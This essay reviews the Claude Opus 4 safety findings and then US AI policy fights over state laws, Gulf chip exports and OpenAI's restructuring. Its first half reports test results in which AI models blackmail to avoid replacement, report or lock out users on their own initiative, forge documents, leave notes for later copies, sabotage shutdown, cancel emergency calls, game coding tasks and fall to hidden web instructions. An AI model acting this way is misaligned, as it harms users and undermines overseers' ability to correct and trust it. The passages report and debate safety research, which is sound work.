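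Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave Opus 4 only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had more options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often it would blackmail people in ordinary use. Opus 4 also made almost no attempt to hide its actions, and Anthropic found little sign of systematic deception or hidden goals.

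In another set of tests, Opus 4 had access to a computer, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and an instruction such as "take initiative". In one, it worked for a simulated drug company planning to hide deaths in a clinical trial, and the system prompt told it to act boldly and follow its conscience. In response to a loosely related question, Opus 4 emailed regulators and a news organisation before the user could step in. In other cases it locked users out of their systems. Earlier models had done similar things. Anthropic searched 414 test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions and found 58 by Opus 4 and 45 by the older Sonnet 3.7.

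The most alarming results came from an early version. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that this version used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. The model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs. Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic.

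Anthropic attributed most of this to early versions' willingness to obey almost any system prompt, including prompts to help plan terrorist attacks. Most of Apollo's prompts had told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. It restored the data and made several other changes, after which Opus 4 was about as cautious as earlier models. Mowshowitz valued the admission because the mistake served as a natural experiment, suggesting that a model obeys harmful system prompts unless trained not to.

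Apollo never tested the repaired version. Anthropic relied on its own tests to judge that the final model behaved roughly like others already in use. Mowshowitz thought Apollo should have tested the model again. *notes on claude 4 system card* agrees, arguing that a second outside assessment would have been worth nearly as much as the first, but it considers a catastrophe from releasing Opus 4 quite unlikely. Because Apollo had given the document's most severe warning, Anthropic's own reassurance was a poor substitute for a retest.

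The system card also included Anthropic's first assessment of model welfare, which asks whether a model might have experiences that matter morally. Given pairs of tasks and the option of doing nothing, Opus 4 preferred doing nothing to 87% of the harmful tasks. Two copies of Opus 4 left to talk freely nearly always discussed consciousness, then moved on to gratitude and what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state. When Eleos AI Research interviewed the model, small changes of wording could make it claim to be a person or dismiss the idea. Answers this unstable are poor evidence about experience, and Anthropic was not confident that its results revealed anything about welfare. Mowshowitz still approved of starting this work early, because he thought the alternative was to start too late.

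### Designed or discovered?

Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, summarised the findings on X. One of his posts listed what Opus 4 would do if it thought a user was doing something "egregiously immoral", but left out the test conditions. The entrepreneur Austen Allred asked whether Anthropic's staff had lost their minds. His post got 1.1 million views before he deleted it. Others called the behaviour a deliberate plot, and one wanted the company shut down. Bowman deleted his own post and explained that the behaviour required unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions.

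Allred soon accepted that nobody had intended the behavior, but blamed Anthropic's "over-the-top focus on safety and alignment". He predicted that getting an OpenAI model to do the same would take a lot of work. The developer Theo Browne, who described himself as an Anthropic hater, got the same behavior from OpenAI's o4-mini in 15 minutes, and then from xAI's Grok 3 mini. These quick tests refute the theory that Anthropic's focus on safety was the cause.

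Mowshowitz argued that the critics were punishing Anthropic for looking for problems. He quoted at length from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe for decades and seldom defends AI companies. Yudkowsky argued that a company learns to stop reporting if people get angry at its voluntary reports, whereas OpenAI would learn to look harder if people got angry at it for failing to find or publish the same thing. He thought it fair to blame Anthropic for building a more powerful model, and wanted government-appointed observers whose reports companies could not suppress.

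The critics would have had a better argument if they had attacked Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with behaviours it knew about but had not designed. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post pointed out that calling a behaviour unexpected does not justify keeping it, because a developer can train it away. Anthropic knew about the whistleblowing and released the model with a warning to be careful with prompts like "take initiative". One of the report's co-authors later wrote that the team had tried to reduce it, probably without much effect. For blackmail, the team had avoided training on close copies of the test, because it did not understand the cause and thought this would be too narrow a fix. That was sensible, given Mowshowitz's worry about fixes that only hide a problem, but it left the behaviour in the product.

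### Should an AI ever report its user?

Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, defended Anthropic's openness but thought an AI should never contact the authorities on its own. He wrote that companies sometimes have a legal duty to report what they find in their logs, but that this is not the AI's job. He added that states must not be able to use AI to control their populations.

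Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, took the other side. He expected AI to be able to replace more than half of workers within five years, and asked whether anyone wanted a workforce that could never blow the whistle, however vile its orders. As a psychiatrist, he is legally required to report a patient who is molesting a child. Society has good reasons to protect what people tell doctors, lawyers and priests in confidence, but it doesn't extend that protection to a drug company that hires someone to fake its data.

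Mowshowitz agreed that society depends on the possibility that employees will expose an extreme crime, and that a workforce of perfectly obedient AIs would remove that possibility. But he distinguished refusing an order from turning against the person who gave it. He sided with those who want present-day AIs, which still serve as tools, never to go to the press or the authorities unprompted. He added that nobody knew how to guarantee this while keeping an agent useful.

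Mowshowitz's position is the better one for now, mainly because of false alarms. If one session in 100,000 involves serious fraud, and the model always notices it but also wrongly suspects one innocent session in 10,000, it will report about ten innocent users for every guilty one. A human employee can ask a colleague or check a filing cabinet, but an agent may see only a few documents, and some may be forged. The journalist Kelsey Piper thought that o3 and Claude had handled the test cases correctly. Mowshowitz found that reasonable but still didn't want to risk the errors. Alexander's argument will become stronger if AIs take over whole departments, because there may be no human left to notice the fraud.

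### What contrived tests can show

The writer nostalgebraist, known for essays on how language models work, doubted that the assessment could catch a dangerous model. Anthropic tested many versions during training and used the results to guide further training, so whatever it released was bound to pass most of the tests. A deceptive model that recognised the tests would also pass, and its system card would look much the same.

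The report's co-author replied that Anthropic had never offered the alignment tests as proof of safety. The argument for releasing Opus 4 rested mainly on its limited abilities. Most of the tests were also searches for new ways to make the model misbehave, so there was no fixed set of tests to memorise. But the co-author conceded that these methods would not be enough for a future model able to hide its intentions, so Anthropic's defence will not hold as models improve.

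Mowshowitz had called the problems "probably universal among models at this capability level". He had little direct evidence on blackmail beyond a post by the researcher Aengus Lynch. In June, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Lynch and colleagues that tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios. In the main blackmail test, Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

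Mowshowitz was right that the problem went far beyond Anthropic, but wrong that o3 would blackmail "with far less provocation". OpenAI's reasoning models misread the original scenario, and in an adapted version o3 blackmailed in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Palisade had found that o3 sabotaged a shutdown script even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. o3 therefore resisted shutdown in one test but rarely blackmailed in another, which fits poorly with the general "self-preservation drive" Mowshowitz described.

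In a harsher scenario, the executive who planned the shutdown was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Willison reports that most of the models cancelled the call in at least some runs, including Opus 4 in 65% and Sonnet 4 in 22%. He called the scenario "particularly contrived".

Nostalgebraist also objected that nobody had explained what real situation these stories represented, and tested this objection by rewriting the blackmail scenario. In the new versions, a company was switching one product feature from Opus 4 to o3, and the staff behaved more professionally. Opus 4 blackmailed in only one of 30 runs, but it tried to undermine the switch in about half of them, sometimes by leaking news of an affair or inventing technical problems. Nostalgebraist found this more alarming than the original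 result. When nostalgebraist changed one version by removing an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, all signs of self-preservation disappeared from its ten runs. Removing the same instruction from the original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

Anthropic's side answered that the study was meant only to prove that there are situations in which a model does something terrible without instructions to misbehave. *AIs will be used in "unhinged" configurations* adds that real deployments are full of strange prompts and software faults, so an unrealistic test may resemble real use more than critics suppose. Nostalgebraist's results support both sides. The behaviour persists in a more believable office scenario, but a single ordinary-looking sentence can switch it on or off. Tests like these can show that a model is capable of blackmail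 and help to find the triggers, but they can't show how often it will happen. Another reason for caution is that, in the June study, Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

The cause is also in dispute. Mowshowitz saw an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay in operation. But Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said the models in the June study were protecting themselves for no higher purpose. According to *Root-Cause Analysis* (2026), Anthropic later traced the blackmail to stories about evil AI in its training data, and made a technique for countering it a standard part of training. If so, Opus 4 was partly imitating those stories. That would be easier to fix than blackmail the model arrived at by reasoning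 about its goals, but no less dangerous in a model with access to real email.

### Usefulness and the competition

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic now had "probably the best and most useful models on the planet", though not as big a leap as they might have been. He noted substantial gains on coding benchmarks at unchanged prices. Opus 4 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, five times as much as Sonnet 4. Fortune (2025) reported that both models beat OpenAI's latest on a software engineering benchmark and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed.

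Some users said they would never use a model that might report them. Mowshowitz thought this fear was absurd, since a user would have to provide the tools, the instructions to act boldly and the apparent crime. He expected the ASL-3 filters to annoy few people outside some areas of biology, chemistry and nuclear physics, and anyone they did annoy could switch to Sonnet 4, o3 or Gemini. He was pleased that the new models cheated on coding tasks much less than Sonnet 3.7, although they still did so, mostly when the task was impossible. He worried more about agents, because hidden instructions on a web page or in an email still took over Opus 4 in 11% of Anthropic's tests with all its defences on. He would have let it use only approved sites.

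Anthropic led mainly in coding, and its rivals were strong elsewhere. At its I/O conference on May 20, Google had presented Veo 3, which generates video with matching sound, and upgrades to Gemini 2.5. Anthropic had no video model. Claude also had direct competition in coding from OpenAI's Codex, an agent released on May 16 that works on several programming tasks at once in the cloud. On June 10 OpenAI added o3-pro, a slower version of o3 that uses more computing power on each answer. It was built for hard questions that can wait, whereas Anthropic was selling Opus 4 for long stretches of work with tools, where a model's initiative matters most.

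## Who should govern AI: state laws, chip exports and OpenAI's nonprofit

On May 22, Anthropic published what it found when it tested Claude Opus 4 for blackmail, though no law required it to run the test or publish the results. The same day, the House of Representatives voted to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Earlier that month, the Trump administration had scrapped the main rule on exporting AI chips, and OpenAI had given up a plan to leave its nonprofit's control. In each dispute, Mowshowitz wanted to keep a check that others were trying to remove.

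### The moratorium

The House text covered existing state and local AI laws as well as new ones, and put no federal rules in their place. Its sponsors attached it to the year's budget bill because a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. But the Byrd rule bars provisions unrelated to the budget from such bills, so the moratorium needed a link to federal money.

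The House version made the AI moratorium part of an upgrade of the Commerce Department's computers, according to R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. The Senate Commerce Committee linked it more strongly to funding by requiring states to comply if they wanted money from a federal broadband programme, Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. A later version put less money at stake, and Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* suggested that California and New York might then decide that regulating AI was worth losing the money.

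Supporters of the moratorium wanted one national market. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, had floated the idea in 2024, drawing on a 1998 law that barred state and local taxes on internet transactions. More than 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures, according to Tene's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025). Start-ups often can't pay lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules, as large companies can. In *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025), the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng regretted the moratorium's defeat. He argued that a patchwork of state laws would hamper innovation, and that early rules invite lobbying and hurt open-source developers. One of Mowshowitz's readers added that any significant state law on AI is in effect a national one, because the internet crosses state borders.

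Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, went through the 1,000 bills, and Mowshowitz reported the results in *AI #123*. About 40% were not really about AI. About 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers, and 80% of state bills never become law. That reduces 1,000 bills to 600, then 60, then about 12 new laws a year nationwide. Adler thought at most 40 or so bills a year mattered for the most advanced models, which would mean about eight laws. Mowshowitz granted that eight could add up and that even one can be a big deal. Adler was counting duties on developers, so his figure largely leaves out laws on businesses that use AI, for instance to screen job applicants. Those laws are more likely to affect a small firm.

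Mowshowitz's main objection to the moratorium was that Congress hardly passes laws any more, so blocking the states would leave AI unregulated. He also argued that Congress could wait until a particular state law caused trouble, since it can override laws already in force, as the moratorium would have done. The first argument weakens the second, because a Congress that rarely passes laws might leave a bad state law in place for years. But if Congress is slow either way, a few lingering bad laws seem a smaller risk than ten years with almost no AI laws.

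Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quoted in his post on the Claude 4 safety report, objected to the moratorium's length. Piper noted that the outcry over Claude reporting its users came a week after people on Twitter had broadly supported the moratorium. If AI agents did start calling the police, Piper wrote, a state might want rules about it, but under the moratorium it would have to wait for a Congress that "can only do one thing a year". New stories about what these models could do were appearing every week, and Piper thought it was "absurdly irresponsible" to prevent states from acting for a decade.

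Republicans decided the outcome. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft backed the moratorium, but a group of Republican governors and Steve Bannon's supporters wrote against it. On June 29 Senator Ted Cruz, who led the push, agreed to a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn that cut the term to five years and tried to exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's names and likenesses. Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium* that the new wording seemed not to protect the laws its drafters wanted to exempt. Blackburn backed out and moved to strike the provision. The Senate struck it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, during a 27-hour voting session (Inside Privacy, *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*), and then passed the budget bill by 51 to 50.

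Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the 99 votes to strip it suggest. The one dissenter, Thom Tillis, was voting against every amendment on principle. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, Mowshowitz at first thought senators had rushed to join the winning side, then corrected the post when Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute explained that the near-unanimous vote was a way to save face. Mowshowitz later concluded that both explanations were partly right, since support collapsed once opponents had a majority and Republican leaders then hid the real split.

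Hardly anyone in the fight had mentioned catastrophic risk. The influential opponents distrusted big tech companies and worried about children, copyright and bias against conservatives. Mowshowitz concluded that people fighting a bad bill can raise every valid objection, since they need to change only a few votes, but that people promoting a good bill should give their real reasons. A reader drew the opposite lesson, that a campaign wins by recruiting allies who care about other issues.

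Mowshowitz's advice on good bills came partly from Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares believed that SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had suffered because politicians took it for ordinary industry regulation. Someone who helped write it told Soares that it had just been slightly too controversial. The fate of California's next attempt, SB 53, fits the second explanation better. That bill dropped the liability provisions, mainly required published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and incident reports, and became law in 2025.

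Mowshowitz also warned, correctly, that the moratorium's backers would try again. In November 2025, *AI #143* (2025) described what looked like an all-out White House push for a full moratorium. The next month, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte offered federal transparency rules in exchange for a moratorium on state laws. In *AI #172*, Mowshowitz wrote that the draft bill from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan was serious but looked weak. Congress had passed none of this by early December 2026, when Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major federal proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws.

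States have since passed their own AI laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028.

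These laws hardly affect Ng's small developers. New York's applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the Illinois law also covers only the largest. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei pointed to such exemptions in August when Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser in 2025, attacked Anthropic's support for regulation. Each state law also makes it harder to win support for a federal ban on such laws. In Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project says that safety advocates "have a stronger hand to play" once stronger laws exist.

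### Chips for the Gulf

The race with China in *AI 2027* was also central to the argument over chips. In its last weeks, the Biden administration had published the AI Diffusion Rule, which governed exports of advanced AI chips and model weights worldwide. The rule sorted countries into tiers: close allies could buy fairly freely, China was barred from buying, and most countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), faced limits on how many chips they could get and conditions on how they used them. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* recounts that the Trump administration announced the repeal on May 12, days before the rule's deadline.

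Trump then toured the Gulf and announced the deals. The UAE would host a campus drawing five gigawatts of power, with talk of 500,000 top chips a year. Bloomberg reported that 80% of the chips would go to American companies and 20% to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Humain, a Saudi company, would get several hundred thousand Nvidia processors, starting with 18,000.

Sacks, whose team negotiated the deals, argued that the fastest way to win a technology race is to get the most countries using your technology. On this view, a long rule that treats friendly governments as second-class customers drives them towards Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. SemiAnalysis also defended the deals. Its analysts expected America to gain Gulf money, much-needed electricity and a region tied to American technology, but warned that security would have to be good enough to stop theft of model weights.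 *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) makes a similar case for setting standards early, so that emerging markets choose American suppliers over Chinese ones.

In *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA*, Mowshowitz argued that Sacks was wrong to focus on who sold the chips, because it matters much more who has the computing power when someone builds superintelligence. Nvidia could already sell every chip it made, so each chip sent to Abu Dhabi was one fewer for American data centres. He didn't believe Huawei would supply the chips instead, because China was itself short of them and would have to take them from its own companies. He disclosed that he owned Nvidia shares.

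This reasoning depends on American companies having enough electricity to run the chips. Mowshowitz acknowledged this, writing that Gulf money and power would matter far more if the chips would otherwise sit idle. A commenter pointed out that five gigawatts is only about 1% of average American electricity use, so the country could supply that much by running existing plants harder. But spare national capacity doesn't help a data centre that can't get a grid connection. Mowshowitz blamed the shortage on policy and wanted the government to fix it at home. That would be the better solution, but it doesn't settle what to do with the chips until someone builds the power lines.

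His argument about security was stronger. Sacks had suggested that an inspector could check for smuggling by counting the server racks in a data centre. Mowshowitz answered that somebody could swap in dummy chips, and that counting racks wouldn't stop Chinese companies from renting the computing power remotely, which he thought was the bigger danger. He asked o3 how many chips would leak from a G42 site guarded this way and got a range of 5% to 50%, or 1% to 10% of the whole UAE deployment. His objection doesn't depend on that estimate, which is worth very little because it came from a model he had called a lying liar a month before.

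Mowshowitz stopped short of condemning the deals. He conceded that strong enough security terms, which nobody had published, could make them defensible, and that he might be underrating the two countries as allies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed what to look for, including the number of chips, who benefits, the security measures and the concessions America gets. Mowshowitz especially liked the idea of treating the chips as something America gives up in return for something else.

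Some readers who share Mowshowitz's fear of superintelligence asked why he was helping either country to win. One wanted a few more years before superintelligence arrived, and welcomed American mistakes that slowed everyone down. Mowshowitz was arguing from his opponents' premises, and said that even someone who cares only about beating China should want to keep the chips. This tactic can persuade a China hawk, but it also supports the race that Mowshowitz wants to avoid.

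Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* notes that "the chips did not flow" after the repeal, because older Biden-era rules still required government approval. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, a small fraction of the numbers in the deals announced in May. Washington could therefore still demand security terms for each licence, which was roughly what Mowshowitz had hoped for, though without the general limits he wanted.

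In 2026 the administration used the same kind of power against an American company. According to *AI #173*, the White House used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic released their successors in November. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* predicted a push for wider export controls as officials grew more worried about what the newest models could do.

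### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up an unusual commercial arm. Investors could earn only up to a cap, with the excess going to the nonprofit, and the operating agreement put the mission ahead of any duty to make a profit. OpenAI later planned to release this business from the nonprofit's control. Elon Musk, former employees and legal scholars fought the plan, as Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* recounts.

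On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. The commercial arm would still become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. OpenAI would drop the profit caps and give the nonprofit a large block of shares instead.

Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman told employees the decision followed talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could block a restructuring. He said the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many companies. OpenAI's lawyers later told California's attorney general that the company's structure had deterred many potential investors.

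In *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, Mowshowitz called the new structure "not ideal but ultimately acceptable", provided that the nonprofit kept real authority, got fair value for what it gave up and spent the money on its mission. He agreed that the old arrangement put investors off, but he didn't accept Altman's reason for dropping the profit caps. He argued that caps make sense whenever a few companies have real market power, and that they would be harmless under perfect competition because nobody would earn enough to reach them.

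He worried most about the nonprofit's authority over the company. *AI #117* covers a May 15 letter in which OpenAI's lawyers said the nonprofit would be able to fire the new company's directors. Under the old structure, the nonprofit ran the business and could itself forbid the release of a dangerous model. With only the power to fire, it would have to learn of the danger in time, replace the directors and rely on the new ones to stop the release. Those directors would also owe duties to shareholders. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours pointed out that investors with billions at stake could sue if the company put its mission first, whereas legal scholars knew of no case in which a court had enforced a Delaware PBC's public purpose. The finance chief of SoftBank, which had put $30 billion into OpenAI, said of the new plan that "nothing has really changed".

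However, the old powers had been weaker in practice than on paper. When the nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023, he was back within five days and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Mowshowitz never expected the board to stop a reckless chief executive, but he valued the structure because it would protect Altman from investors and lawsuits if he chose to do the right thing.

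OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Mowshowitz titled his post on it *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He compared the deal to talking a mugger down to half your money, because the nonprofit had previously held most of the rights to future profits.

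A simplified example shows what the nonprofit gave up. Suppose the caps had let investors take the first $1 trillion of profits and given the nonprofit the rest. If OpenAI earns $800 billion in total, the nonprofit gets nothing under the caps and $208 billion with a 26% stake. If it earns $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets $9 trillion under the caps and only $2.6 trillion with the stake. The caps are better for the nonprofit if total profits exceed about $1.35 trillion. They protected its share in the case OpenAI's founders had in mind, where AGI creates enormous wealth. The nonprofit also has a warrant that gives it more shares if the price rises steeply, but this replaces only part of that protection. Still, calling the exchange a theft goes too far. The company is worth $500 billion partly because investors expected the caps to disappear, so the nonprofit's old claim can't simply be valued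 as a share of that sum.

The outcome on authority was somewhat better than Mowshowitz had feared in May. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Delaware's attorney general also required, as a condition of not objecting, that the directors consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the original plan, had wanted the mission to come first in every decision, but the directors may still weigh it against profit in commercial ones. OpenAI has since filed to go public, which would make the directors answerable to many more shareholders.
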